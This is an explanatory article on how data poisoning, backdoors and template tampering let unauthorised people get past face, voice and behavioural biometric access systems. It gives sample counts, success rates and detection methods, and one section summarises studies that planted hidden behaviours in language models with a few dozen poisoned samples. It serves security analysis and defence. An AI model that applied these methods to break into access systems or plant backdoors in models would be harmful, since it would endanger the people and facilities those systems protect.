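# How one person secretly added to a biometric system's training list can gain access, and how this could be detected or prevented

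## How does a biometric system learn whom to admit?

Biometric access control uses a bodily or behavioural trait, such as a face, a fingerprint or a manner of typing, to decide who may enter a building or use a device. Most current systems rely on machine learning. For face recognition, engineers collect many example photos instead of writing rules, and a training procedure adjusts a program's internal numbers, called weights, until the program's answers fit the examples. The finished system's decisions therefore depend on the examples and on whoever was able to add to them.

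Suppose a company wants a camera at its entrance to admit only its 500 employees. The personnel department approves a list of their names, the authorised list. An engineer gathers 20 photos of each employee, along with 100,000 photos of random people, the random set, as examples of whom to reject. The engineer plans to use these photos to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories, to tell the two groups apart. Before training starts, an outsider bribes someone with access to the photo folders to add 20 photos of the outsider to the 10,000 employee photos. The outsider is now an inserted identity, a person who is not on the authorised list but whose samples are used in training as authorised. The added photos make up 0.2% of the authorised group. Once trained, the system admits the outsider and treats everyone else much as it would have without the added photos.

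This form of bribe works because the company trained its system on photos of the people it should admit. Many systems instead learn from photos of other people and store the list of who may enter separately.

### Three designs

The company's system is a two-class classifier, with the classes "authorised" and "not authorised". For a photo x it computes a score f(x) between 0 and 1, and the door opens if the score is above a threshold, say 0.9. During training, each authorised photo adds −log f(x) to a total penalty, each photo in the random set adds −log(1 − f(x)), and the procedure changes the weights to make the total small. An authorised photo adds about 0.01 if it scores 0.99 and 2.3 if it scores 0.1. The photo's label is the only information about the person's right to enter that affects the penalty.

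Such a classifier does not need to identify which employee is at the door. *AggNet* (Gheisari, Amirian and colleagues, 2022) treats this as an advantage for privacy, since a system can control access by telling group members from non-members without telling members from one another. Its network condenses the faces of a small group into one binary code and compares each newcomer's face with that code. This grouping reduces accuracy. With groups of four and a threshold that let in 1% of non-members, the network recognised 46% of members, and it did worse with larger groups. An earlier scheme had to relearn the group's code whenever someone joined or left. The company's classifier has the same drawback, since it must be retrained for each new employee.

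Once trained, a two-class classifier's only record of whom to admit is in its weights. There may be millions of them, and no single weight corresponds to a particular employee. The photo folders may still exist, but the classifier no longer uses them, so deleting a photo after training does not change whom the system admits.

A classifier can also have one class for each enrolled person, meaning each person whose biometric samples are registered with the system. With 500 employees, the network produces 500 raw outputs, z₁ to z₅₀₀, for each photo. The standard formula for the probability of employee k is exp(zₖ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all 500. These probabilities add up to one even when the photo shows a stranger, so without a further rule the system would always pick an employee. The usual remedy is to reject anyone whose highest probability falls below a threshold. *Person Identification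 from Contextual Motion* (2026) applies this rule to people's movements, with groups of 22 and 170 enrolled users, and finds that it separates enrolled people from strangers better as the system collects more samples of the person. Engineers can also add a 501st class for strangers and train it on the random set.

In this design, an auditor can count the classes and read their labels, so an extra name would stand out against an authorised list of 500. But the connection between a label and a face is still in the weights, and the auditor cannot tell from the label "employee 217" whose photos somebody filed under it.

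A template system separates training from enrolment. A supplier trains a general network on photos of people unconnected with the building, often in huge numbers. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) describes one public collection with 42 million images of 2 million people. The network turns each photo into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that photos of one person lie close together and photos of different people lie far apart. Many networks learn this by sorting the training photos by person. The network must place each photo closer to its own person than to all others by a fixed extra margin, which packs each person's photos into a tight cluster. The trained network can also group photos of people who were not in the training data.

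To enrol an employee, the system computes an embedding from one or more photos and stores it in a table as that employee's template. At the door, it computes a new embedding, compares it with the templates, and admits the person if the similarity is high enough. The weights stay the same when an employee joins or leaves.

*A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) describes a complete system of this kind. A ready-made network produces embeddings of 512 numbers, and a database stores them with each person's name, department and permitted zones. The program rebuilds its search index from that database every time it starts and whenever an operator deletes someone. The system first finds the nearest template, then separately checks whether that person may be in the zone the camera covers.

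A template system records who may enter in a table, so someone with access to it can count the entries and compare them with the authorised list. The embeddings themselves mean nothing to a human reader, and an auditor may not have access to the table. *Biometric Backdoors* (2019) notes that Apple's phones keep face and fingerprint templates in a protected part of the hardware and that the data never leave the device. This protects the templates from theft but also prevents an outside auditor from inspecting them.

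### Scores, thresholds and errors

Every design ends by comparing a score with a threshold. Some systems measure distance instead of similarity, so they accept a match when the score is below the threshold. In an example from *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2024), two photos of Rowan Atkinson have embeddings 0.12 apart, while the embeddings of a photo of Atkinson and one of Bruce Lee are 1.32 apart. With a threshold of 0.25, the system accepts the first pair as the same person and rejects the second.

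Any threshold leads to two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of unauthorized people's attempts that the system accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of authorized people's attempts that it rejects. Suppose the company tests its door with 1,000 attempts by employees and 100,000 by strangers. At a similarity threshold of 0.6, the door rejects 5 of the employees' attempts and accepts 10 of the strangers', so the false non-match rate is 0.5% and the false match rate is 1 in 10,000. At 0.7, it rejects 20 of the employees' attempts and accepts 1 of the strangers', which raises the false non-match rate to 2% and lowers the false match rate to 1 in 100,000.

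Engineers therefore usually fix the false match rate first and derive the threshold from it. *Damnatio Memoriae* (2026), a study of face recognition networks, compares photos of different people, none of whom is enrolled, and chooses the threshold that only 1 in 10,000 of these comparisons passes, or 1 in 100 for a looser setting. Dumitru and Spînu instead tried several thresholds on a test with 96 enrolled people and 4,069 strangers. Their system correctly identified 83.0% of the photos of enrolled people at a strict distance threshold of 0.8 and 97.0% at 1.0, and it accepted no strangers at any threshold tested. That is a good result for a small system, though zero errors in 4,069 attempts is still consistent with a true false match rate as high as about 1 in 1,400.

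The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs much larger tests in its continuing evaluation of face recognition algorithms that developers submit. Its one-to-one test asks whether two photos show the same person. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications* covers the October and November 2026 results. When comparing visa photos with pictures taken at a border, the two best algorithms had a false non-match rate of 0.14% at a false match rate of one in a million. On pictures from self-service kiosks, where travellers may not face the camera, the best rate was 3.72%. Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* reports that NIST now requires newcomers to its one-to-many test to have an error rate of 2.5% or less on the visa photos, and that roughly three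 in ten of the algorithms with published results do not meet that limit.

When nobody presents a badge, a door has to run a one-to-many search, which compares the person's face with every template. Each stranger then gets as many chances of a false match as there are templates. If the comparisons were independent, a door with 500 templates and a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 per comparison would admit nearly 5% of strangers. At a rate of one in a million, it would admit about 1 in 2,000. For this reason, NIST's one-to-many test limits the rate of false matches per search. Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* reports that one newcomer's algorithm missed 0.05% of enrolled people among about 640,000 identities, with thresholds that allowed a false match in 0.3% of searches for people who were not enrolled.

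### Which design is in use

The template system is the norm for face recognition. Kim and colleagues present it as the basic framework of modern face recognition, and NIST's tests are designed around it, since they measure how well an algorithm compares photos of people it was not trained to recognise. The practical reason is that the people a system must recognise change, as when staff join or leave. Unnervik and colleagues point out that a developer can seldom know at training time everyone the system will have to recognise. A company that buys a face recognition product today will most likely get a network that somebody else trained and an empty table for templates.

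Classifiers remain in use where the group is small and fixed. *Non-frontal face recognition using GANs and memristor-based classifiers* (2026) describes a classifier with a fixed set of identities as suitable for access control and police watchlists because it needs little computation, though it notes that the assumption of a fixed set rarely holds in less controlled settings. Small systems can also enrol users informally. In the smart door of *Two-Factor Authentication Smart Entryway Using Modified LBPH Algorithm* (2025), the program compares a visitor's face with stored users and, if it finds no match, prompts the administrator to choose whether to register the visitor as a new authorised user, so one person's answer is enough to extend the list.

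Per-user classifiers are now used mainly in behavioural biometrics, which recognises people by how they type, move a mouse or touch a screen. *Transfer Learning of Keystroke Dynamics for Cross-Device User Authentication* (Kaluarachchi, Kandanaarachchi and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate two-class classifier for each of 114 people. One class holds the user's own typing samples, each 150 keystrokes long, and the other holds an equal number of samples from other people. Each classifier is like the company's door classifier, but with only one authorised person. The equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally frequent, is 14.2% when a user moves from a phone to a tablet. For mouse movements, *Temporal Image Representations for Mouse Dynamics Authentication* (Li, Devlen and Hou, 2026) reports equal error rates between 0.59%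 and 12.70% for its best method, depending on the test data. Error rates at the upper end would be far too high for a door, but can be tolerable for a background check that runs alongside a password.

Some behavioural systems do not use a random set. *BioMoTouch* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fits a one-class classifier to the legitimate user's touches alone, on the grounds that a phone has no other data when its owner enrols, and reaches an equal error rate of 0.27% with 38 participants. Training and enrolment are then the same step. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) describes the general scheme, in which the system records the user's behaviour during an initial training phase, compiles a profile, and then compares behaviour with that profile throughout each session. The system therefore accepts whoever supplied the samples in the training phase.

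### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Security researchers call what happened in the company's photo folders data poisoning, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding or altering training data. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. A trigger is the input feature that activates the backdoor. In the example from Unnervik and colleagues, the trigger is a checkerboard pattern. When the pattern appears in Bruce Lee's photo, the distance to Rowan Atkinson's photo drops from 1.32 to 0.19. This is below the threshold of 0.25, so the backdoored network accepts Lee as Atkinson. Without the pattern, the network behaves normally.

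An inserted identity needs no added pattern, because the trigger is the person's own face. The photos in the folder are genuine and unaltered, and only the label is false. Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) showed in *Facial Misrecognition Systems* that ordinary photos of chosen people can also trigger a backdoor in a template system, although they planted theirs by editing the network's weights, not by adding training data. Unnervik and colleagues list an infiltrator on the data collection team as one way a backdoor could get into a face recognition system. They wrote that people could only speculate about whether anyone had done this to a system in real use, because the available detection methods were too limited to settle it.

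## What changes when one extra person is added to the training list?

The training procedure still works, and it fits the outsider's photos in the same way as everyone else's. The only fault is that 20 labels are false. Someone checking the data can see that a photo of a dog is wrongly labelled "cat", but a photo of a face doesn't show whether the person may enter the building, which depends on the personnel department's list.

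Retraining the classifier also involves the same steps and the same kind of data for an inserted person as for a genuine new employee. If the system can learn to recognize a new employee from 20 photos, it can learn to recognize an inserted person from the same number about as reliably.

The outsider's 20 photos can affect training even though they are only 0.2% of the authorised photos, because the penalty for each authorised photo, −log f(x), grows as its score f(x) falls. Suppose the network has already learned the employees, so that each of their 10,000 photos scores 0.99 and adds about 0.01 to the penalty, for a total of about 100. If each of the outsider's photos scores 0.01, it adds about 4.6, and the 20 photos together add about 92, nearly as much as all the employees' photos. Each photo also pushes the network's raw output upwards with a strength of 1 − f(x), which is 0.99 for the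 outsider's photos and 0.01 for the employees'. Photos the network has not yet fitted therefore have the most influence on training, and a flexible enough network will end up fitting them.

### A worked example

A real network has far too many weights for anyone to follow its scores by hand, but a much simpler classifier shows the same effect. Suppose a program turns every photo into an embedding and measures the similarity of two photos by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Assume that two different photos of one person always have a cosine of 0.7, and that photos of different people have a cosine of 0. The score of a new photo x is

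s(x) = Σ exp(10(cos(x, a) − 1)) − 0.1 × Σ exp(10(cos(x, r) − 1)),

where the first sum runs over all authorised photos a and the second over all photos r in the random set. The door opens if the score is above 0.5. The factor 0.1 balances the two groups, since the random set has ten times as many photos. Unlike a neural network, this classifier keeps its training photos and consults them every time, which makes each photo's influence easy to read off.

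Each authorised photo adds exp(−3), or 0.0498, to the score if it shows the person at the door, and exp(−10), or 0.0000454, if it shows somebody else. Before being added to the list, the outsider matches nobody, so the 10,000 authorised photos add a total of 0.454. The 100,000 random photos subtract 0.1 × 100,000 × 0.0000454, which is also 0.454. The outsider's score is therefore 0, and the door stays shut.

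Now the bribed employee adds 20 photos of the outsider. When the outsider comes to the door, the camera takes a new photo, and each of the 20 adds 0.0498 to its score. The total is 0.996, about twice the threshold. The same 20 photos add only 20 × 0.0000454, or about 0.001, to anyone else's score.

| Person at the door | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 0.000 | 0.996 |
| Employee | 0.995 | 0.996 |
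| Any other stranger | 0.000 | 0.001 |

The outsider now scores the same as an employee. Eleven photos would have been enough, since 11 × 0.0498 is 0.548, while ten give 0.498 and just miss the threshold. The number needed depends strongly on how similar the photos are to the one taken at the door. The outsider would need 4 photos at a cosine of 0.8, 28 at 0.6, and 75 at 0.5. An employee with 20 photos would also be refused if lighting or camera angle lowered the cosine to 0.6, because the score would be about 0.37.

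### When the outsider is also in the random set

The random set might also contain photos of the outsider, for instance because both collections draw on the same public photos. Suppose 20 of its 100,000 photos show the outsider. Each subtracts 0.1 × 0.0498, or about 0.005, from the outsider's score. Together they lower it from 0.996 to 0.896, which is still high enough to open the door. With the groups balanced, one photo labelled "authorised" counts as much as ten labelled "not authorised", and it takes 100 photos of the outsider in the random set to bring the score just below 0.5. If every photo counted equally, 20 photos on each side would cancel out.

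*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result about this conflict between labels. It considers a learner that treats each subgroup of the data separately and makes as few errors as possible on its training examples. Such a learner must give every subgroup its most common label, so an attacker who controls more than half of a subgroup's labels determines the answer for the whole subgroup. If each person's photos form a subgroup and the outsider is not in the random set, the attacker controls all the labels on the outsider's photos.

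Research on simpler classifiers supports this. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) compared how many added examples it takes to make a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a straight line or flat surface, misclassify different subgroups. The best predictor was how much worse the attacker's intended classifier fits the clean data than one trained without the attack. Where the difference was small, few examples were enough. A door classifier that admits one extra person fits the clean data almost perfectly if that person does not appear in them, so by this measure inserting an identity should be easy. Adding correctly labelled photos of the outsider to the random set makes the attack harder, but this protects only against people in that set.

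### The insider experiment of 2017

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) is an early description of an attack by a bribed insider. In its scenario, a company replaces its badges with face recognition and has its own team collect the training photos. One team member secretly adds a few extra samples, without knowing the network's design or seeing the rest of the data.

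Their best-known result is that five samples among about 600,000 were enough to make a network identify a photo of one person as someone else. The network had a class for each of 1,283 people. The researchers made five copies of one person's photo, adding faint random noise that changed each colour value by at most 5 on a scale from 0 to 255. They labelled the copies as a different person, the target user, and trained the network. They then tested it on the original photo and 20 new noisy copies. In all ten repetitions, the network identified every one of these images as the target user, with a confidence close to 1. Its accuracy on ordinary test photos was between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% for a network trained on clean data.

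Chen and colleagues did not report whether a new photo of the same person would also have passed. They repeated the experiment with 50 camera photos of five friends, but again used each photo as its own starting point. In the toy classifier, if a noisy copy has a cosine of 0.99 with the other copies, each of the five adds 0.905 to its score, for a total of 4.5. A new photo of the same person, with a cosine of 0.7, scores only 5 × 0.0498, or 0.25. The toy classifier would therefore have accepted every image in the experiment but rejected the new photo. The people in the main experiment also had at least 100 images each in the dataset under their real names, which would have made a new photo more likely to be identified correctly.

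The experiment shows that a large network can memorise one image from a few samples with no visible loss of accuracy, but not how many ordinary photos it would take for the network to accept a person.

### Subgroups and unseen samples

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) give evidence that false labels carry over to unseen images. They used a trained network to sort images into 100 clusters of similar ones, then added more images like those in one cluster to the training data with a wrong label. After retraining, they measured the model's errors on other images from that cluster that it had never seen. These images were unaltered and carried no trigger.

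On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, adding 126 images to a training set of 25,000 produced a 74% error rate on the worst-hit cluster. On UTKFace, a collection of face photos, adding 29 images to 7,000 raised the error rate on the worst-hit cluster by 50 percentage points. Across the ten worst-hit clusters, with about as many false labels as true ones, the error rate rose by an average of 52 points on CIFAR-10 and 33 on UTKFace. Outside the attacked clusters the models lost little accuracy, on average 1.3% and 2.9% for the five worst cases. Jagielski and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that some learners have no purely algorithmic defence against such attacks.

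The CIFAR-10 models named objects and the UTKFace models predicted gender, so neither task was identity recognition. An inserted identity is also a far narrower group than a cluster of similar faces, which can contain many people, and it is unclear whether this makes the attack easier. The attacker usually has no true labels to outweigh, which helps. But Gupta and colleagues found in 1,626 poisoning experiments that very small subgroups were hard to poison. When they defined subgroups by traits such as age and hair colour in celebrity photos, accuracy on the smallest ones fell by only about 9 percentage points on average, and by about 4 points for the smallest subgroups of internet comments. They suggest that the models did not extend the false label across the whole subgroup.

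That finding is probably weaker evidence about a door classifier than it seems. Treating people with the same age and hair colour alike does little to help a network predict gender. The company's 500 employees have no common look that sets them apart from everyone else, so a classifier that admits them all has to learn features that distinguish individuals. Those same features would link the outsider's new photos to the old ones. This is an inference from how the task works, and none of these experiments measures it.

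The closest test of identity involves voices. Li, Baird and Lin (2022), in *Defend Data Poisoning Attacks on Voice Authentication*, labelled an attacker's ordinary recordings as belonging to other users. They also replaced half of each victim's recordings at enrolment, a step similar to the one that Cole, Newman and Lin (2021) had studied for faces in *A New Facial Authentication Pitfall and Remedy in Web Services*. With 5% of the training accounts affected, the network's overall accuracy went from 98.5% to 98.2%, and the attacker could log in to 89.5% of the accounts attacked. But when the network was unpoisoned, the replacement alone let the attacker in to 88.0% of them. In a second network, the attacker's success rate fell from 88.5% to 79.5% when 10% of the training accounts were poisoned. The experiment is therefore good evidence that false identity labels barely affect overall accuracy,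 but weak evidence that they let the attacker in.

### How many samples are needed

Recent work on language models suggests that the number of training samples an attacker controls matters more than their share of the data. Many early studies assumed a share of a tenth or a fifth, which would mean at least 1,000 photos in the company's authorised group. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments that planted a hidden behaviour in models during fine-tuning, which means training them further for a particular use. Between 50 and 90 poisoned samples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

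The number needed is not always constant, though. In the same experiments, a lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, raised it from 20 to 90. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) trained a language model to answer Michael in German and found a sharper cut-off. With 100,000 clean examples, the behaviour disappeared when the number of poisoned examples fell from 500 to 400. The model processed its data in batches of 128, so 500 poisoned examples meant an average of about 0.6 per batch. Adding more clean data to those 500 weakened the behaviour. With 1,500 poisoned examples, it survived at every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 examples.

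The same minimum seems not to apply to face classifiers. If it applied to the company's classifier, 20 photos among 110,000 would be far too few, since only about one in 43 batches of 128 would contain any of them. Chen and colleagues drew 90 images of each person for every pass through the data, so each pass of 115,470 images included, on average, about one of their five false samples. The network still learned from those samples over 450 passes. A classifier trained on the same photos hundreds of times can learn from examples that are rare in any one batch.

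The smallest possible number is one, provided the attacker can design the sample freely. Garofalo, Rimmer and colleagues, in *Fishy Faces*, attacked a face authentication system that trained a classifier on embeddings, and undermined its reliability with a single specially crafted image. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that one sample can be enough without any knowledge of the individual training examples. For a linear classifier with weights w, their training procedure minimises

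½‖w‖² + C × Σ max(0, 1 − y(w·x)),

where x is a training example and y is its label, 1 or −1. The first term is a form of regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps the classifier simple, and a small C makes it stronger. The attacker adds one example of length r that points in a random direction. In data with many dimensions, a random direction has almost nothing in common with the real examples. If it has nothing at all in common with them, the proof requires only that r exceed 1/√C. Otherwise the required length grows with the number of real examples and their overlap with the chosen direction. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of the same pattern to any input.

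This proof covers a designed sample that may be far longer than a real one, and Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a data check would detect it. An outsider's photo cannot be made arbitrarily large, but it has an advantage over the designed pattern because the outsider brings the same face to the door without altering anything.

### Faces and worn triggers

Chen and colleagues also planted triggers in the same kind of network by pasting a picture of purple sunglasses onto photos of various people and labelling the photos as the target user. With 57 such photos, the network identified about 90% of faces wearing those glasses as the target, whoever the person was. Different glasses had no effect. This attack took about ten times as many samples as the one based on a single chosen photo, because the trigger has to work on many different faces, whereas the noisy copies all resemble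 one image.

Real glasses were less dependable. Five friends of the researchers took part, and the training data never showed the person being tested wearing the glasses. With sunglasses and 40 added samples, two of the five passed as the target from every angle tested. The others did not reach a 100% success rate even with 200 samples. Vice's *How to Turn a Pair of Glasses Into an AI-Fooling Spy Tool* illustrated the research with the example of a burglar who pays a company insider and gets past a face scanner by wearing Ray-Bans.

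Anyone can use a trigger such as a particular pair of glasses, so the attacker can lend it, sell it or lose it to someone else. An inserted identity admits only one person, and perhaps a close lookalike. It is also harder to test for. An investigator who suspects a pair of glasses can put them on and stand in front of the camera, but testing for an inserted identity requires the outsider or a photo of the outsider.

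The training data differ too. Photos with a glasses trigger share a feature unrelated to the people in them, and software or an attentive reviewer may notice it. Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems*, created both kinds of tampering in one collection of voice recordings. In some accounts they hid a high-pitched sound in every recording, and in others they replaced half of the recordings with an attacker's. A filter for unusual energy at high frequencies could find the hidden sound. The attacker's recordings were ordinary speech, so the researchers trained a separate network on pairs of recordings from the same account. This works because two people's voices are filed under one name, whereas the company's authorised folder is supposed to contain 500 different faces, so a 501st does not conflict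 with any of them.

### When insertion fails

An insertion can fail because the photos are too few or too similar. In the toy example, ten photos were not enough at a cosine of 0.7. If all 20 photos came from one short burst, taken from the side, and the door camera's frontal picture had a cosine of only 0.5 with them, the outsider would score 20 × exp(−5), or 0.13, and stay outside. If half of the photos were frontal and had a cosine of 0.8, those ten alone would add 1.35 to the score. Employees need varied photos for the same reason, and a company that collects them for its staff also makes its classifier better at learning anyone else in the folder.

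Heavy regularisation can prevent the classifier from making an exception for one person. In the linear classifier of Peinemann and colleagues, suppose k inserted photos all point in the same direction, have length r, and have nothing in common with the other training data. Setting the derivative of the penalty to zero shows that their score after training is kCr², up to a maximum of 1. With r = 1 and C = 0.1, ten photos reach the maximum. With C = 0.01, 20 photos reach only 0.2, and reaching 1 takes 100. But an employee with 20 equally distinctive photos would also reach only 0.2, so this much regularisation would make the system useless for the people it is meant to admit.

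If the toy classifier were too smooth, inserting a photo could not raise the outsider's score without noticeably raising everybody's. The number 10 in its formula controls how quickly a photo's influence fades with distance. With this value, an inserted photo raises the outsider's score exp(7), or about 1,100, times as much as any other stranger's. With a value of 2, the ratio would be only exp(1.4), or about 4. Gupta and colleagues observed something similar in an experiment with artificial two-dimensional data. Poisoning one cluster hardly moved the boundary drawn by a simple linear model, but a network with two layers of 300 units bent its boundary around the cluster. In their tests on comments, accuracy on one subgroup of 314 examples fell by 2 percentage points in the smallest language model and by 82 in a larger one. Modern networks can learn a false case like this because they have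 the capacity to learn rare ones.

Freezing all but the last layer of the network during training gives uneven protection. In the gender task of Jagielski and colleagues, which used a network first trained on pictures of objects, the error rate on the worst cluster rose by 22 percentage points when only the last layer was trained, compared with 50 when the whole network was. Chen and colleagues froze all but the last layer of a network trained on 2.6 million face photos, and five noisy copies of one photo still worked every time. The glasses trigger became harder to plant, with 115 samples giving 86% success and 230 giving 93%. The five copies probably still worked because a good face network already places photos of one person close together, even for people it has never seen. The last layer then only has to assign that small region to the authorised class, which it can easily learn from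 a few photos.

If the whole network is frozen, photos added to its training folder afterwards have no effect, because the network is no longer being trained. A company that buys a finished template system is in this position, though somebody could have tampered with the network before the sale, as in *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021).

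## Does it also work when the system compares a face with a stored record?

Adding the outsider's photos to the training data does not give the outsider access to a template system, even if somebody adds them before training starts. The labels only mark which photos show the same person, and no label means "authorised". Suppose the supplier trains its network on photos of 8,000 strangers, and somebody adds 20 photos of the outsider, correctly labelled as person 8,001. The network learns to place those 20 photos close together and away from everyone else's. If this has any effect at the company's door, it makes the outsider slightly easier to tell apart from the employees.

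Access depends on the template table, and the outsider has no entry in it. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) notes that biometric standards call an outsider who tries their own face a zero-effort impostor. Such an impostor's chance of success is the false match rate.

A bribe can still buy access, but the bribed person has to change the table or corrupt the comparison between photo and template.

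### Adding or replacing a template

The simplest method is to enrol the outsider, which takes one photo and no retraining, and works at once. It also leaves a 501st entry in a table that should have 500, and deleting that entry ends the outsider's access immediately.

An outsider's template stored under an employee's name is harder to notice, because the number of entries and the names stay correct. In 2025, Baptiste David and Tillmann Osswald of the German firm ERNW Research demonstrated such a change on Windows Hello for Business, Microsoft's system for logging in to company computers with a face or fingerprint (Biometric Update, *Security researchers find biometrics vulnerability in Windows Hello for Business*). TechSpot reports that someone with administrator rights on the computer could break the encryption of the template database and implant new biometric data. On stage, one of the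 researchers enrolled his face on a separate laptop and extracted the template from there. Petri's *Critical Vulnerability in Windows Hello for Business Could Allow Unauthorized Device Access* adds that Microsoft's Enhanced Sign-in Security protects against this, but that not all devices support it.

To find a template stored under the wrong name, an auditor has to take a new photo of each employee and compare it with the stored template. If the outsider's template replaced the employee's, the employee can no longer get in and will probably complain. If the system stores several templates per person, both people can get in, but the templates under that name will be far apart.

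In *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested a method that needs no false entry. An employee who is on the authorised list enrols while wearing a printed patch over the parts of the face that the network relies on most. The stored template then depends more on the patch than on the face, so other people who wear the same patch match it. The researchers designed the patches using one network, on which every attempt succeeded. On five other networks, the success rate ranged from 52% to almost 100%, depending on the network and the photo collection, while people without the patch matched at most 1.5% of the time. They also tested five commercial face recognition services and three devices, with success rates of up to 100%.

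In this attack, the training data are clean and every name in the table belongs there. But the patch is easy to see, so someone supervising enrolment could stop the attack, and so could someone reviewing the enrolment photos if the system keeps them. Most of the face recognition users in the researchers' survey said enrolment was usually unsupervised.

### Templates that update themselves

Some systems keep updating their templates after enrolment to account for beards, glasses and ageing. *Biometric Backdoors* describes how Apple's Face ID can add a new sample after a successful match, or after a failed one if the user promptly enters the right passcode. Windows Hello asks for a PIN or password before it updates a template. If a system updates templates without such a check, an attacker may be able to change one without an insider's help.

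The attack in *Biometric Backdoors* requires one photo of the user and repeated access to the camera. The attacker puts on coloured glasses that move the embedding of the attacker's face towards the user's. If the system accepts the face, it adds the sample to the user's template, which moves slightly closer to the attacker's real face. The attacker repeats this with glasses that change the face less, until the system accepts the attacker without glasses.

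The researchers tried this on 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims, with 10 enrolment photos for each victim. They counted an attack as successful once the system accepted more than half of the attacker's photos without glasses. The success rate depended heavily on how the system compared a new photo with the stored samples. These are the results for one of the three networks, FaceNet, when the attacker knew the network:

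| The system compares a new photo with | After 1 attempt | After 3 attempts | After 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| the average of all stored samples | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| an average that gives recent samples more weight | 6% | 55% | 95% |
| the nearest stored sample | 40% | 93% | 95% |

The first rule slows the attacker down because a sample added to ten others moves their average only an eleventh of the way towards itself. Under the last rule, a single stored sample close enough to the attacker's face is enough to gain access. The error rates for the victim and for other people hardly changed under any of the rules, so neither the user nor an accuracy test is likely to detect the attack.

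When the attacker had to design the glasses using a different network from the system's, the success rate after ten attempts fell to between 5% and 30%. The researchers added the glasses to existing photos digitally. Printed glasses worn in front of a real camera would give the attacker less control over the embedding, so the method would probably work less often.

The same researchers built a detector that measures the cosine between the directions of consecutive template updates and raises an alarm if it is too high. The false samples all pull the template towards the same face, so they lie in similar directions from the user's average embedding, while genuine changes scatter more. The detector's equal error rate was between 5.4% and 7.9%, depending on the network. For users with glasses or sunglasses, it was between 11.3% and 14.6%, because glasses also shift a person's embedding in a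 consistent direction. With the threshold at the equal error rate, the detector caught more than 99% of attacks at the second false sample. At that point, the system accepted the attacker's bare face less than 6% of the time.

With an error rate of 7.7%, the detector also flags about one in 13 genuine updates. That may be tolerable, since the system only discards a sample and does not lock anyone out. The 6% figure, however, comes from a system that compares each new photo with the average of all samples. Under the nearest-sample rule, 40% of attacks succeeded after one attempt, and a detector that needs two samples would be too late to stop those.

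### A face that matches everyone

The methods so far all change what the system stores. In *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, Guo, Tondi and Barni instead planted a backdoor in the network that compares faces. Users of their system claim an identity by entering a PIN, and the network computes the probability that a new photo and the photo enrolled under that PIN show the same person. The backdoor makes the network output "same person" whenever either photo shows a particular individual, the face owner. The face owner can then pass as any enrolled user, including people who enrol after the attack.

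The three researchers took turns as the face owner, and each supplied 10 photos for training. The training data consisted of pairs of photos from a collection of 2.9 million pictures of 8,077 people, labelled "same" or "different". In 1%, 2% or 3% of the pairs, the researchers replaced one photo with a photo of the face owner and set the label to "same". They then tested three new photos of each face owner, taken with different cameras and in different lighting, against the enrolled photos of 5,749 people whose pictures had not been used in training.

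| Share of false pairs | Success in one attempt | Success within three attempts | Accuracy on ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6–1.8% | 1.5–2.7% | 94.51% |
| 1% | 56.1–79.3% | 83.8–86.2% | 93.46–94.29% |
| 2% | 81.8–97.3% | 94.7–98.7% | 93.14–94.26% |
| 3% | 85.1–98.2% | 98.9–99.1% | 93.15–94.36% |

The ranges cover the three face owners and, for single attempts, their three test photos. The lowest success rate at 1% came from a side-view photo of a person whose training photos were mostly frontal. The first line shows how often the clean network wrongly accepted the same people.

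All nine networks with the backdoor were 0.15 to 1.37 percentage points less accurate than the clean one. A buyer would not notice this without a clean network for comparison. On a second test with faces from videos, the clean network was 85.9% accurate, and the three with the backdoor were between 85.66% and 85.92% accurate.

The training procedure used 5,611 batches of 3,584 pairs, about 20.1 million in total, so one per cent is about 201,000 false pairs, made from only 10 photos of the face owner. Somebody who slipped those photos into another person's training folder could not produce a similar set. The procedure pairs each photo with only seven others from the same folder, so 10 misfiled photos would give at most 70 false "same" pairs. These would all link the face owner to one person, while the backdoor depends on pairs with thousands of different people.

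The researchers therefore assume an attacker who controls the whole training process, such as a company that trains networks for customers. Their later survey, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), calls this the full control scenario and notes that the customer can check only the finished product. So the Master Key is a risk when choosing a supplier, but a clerk with access to one photo folder could not plant it.

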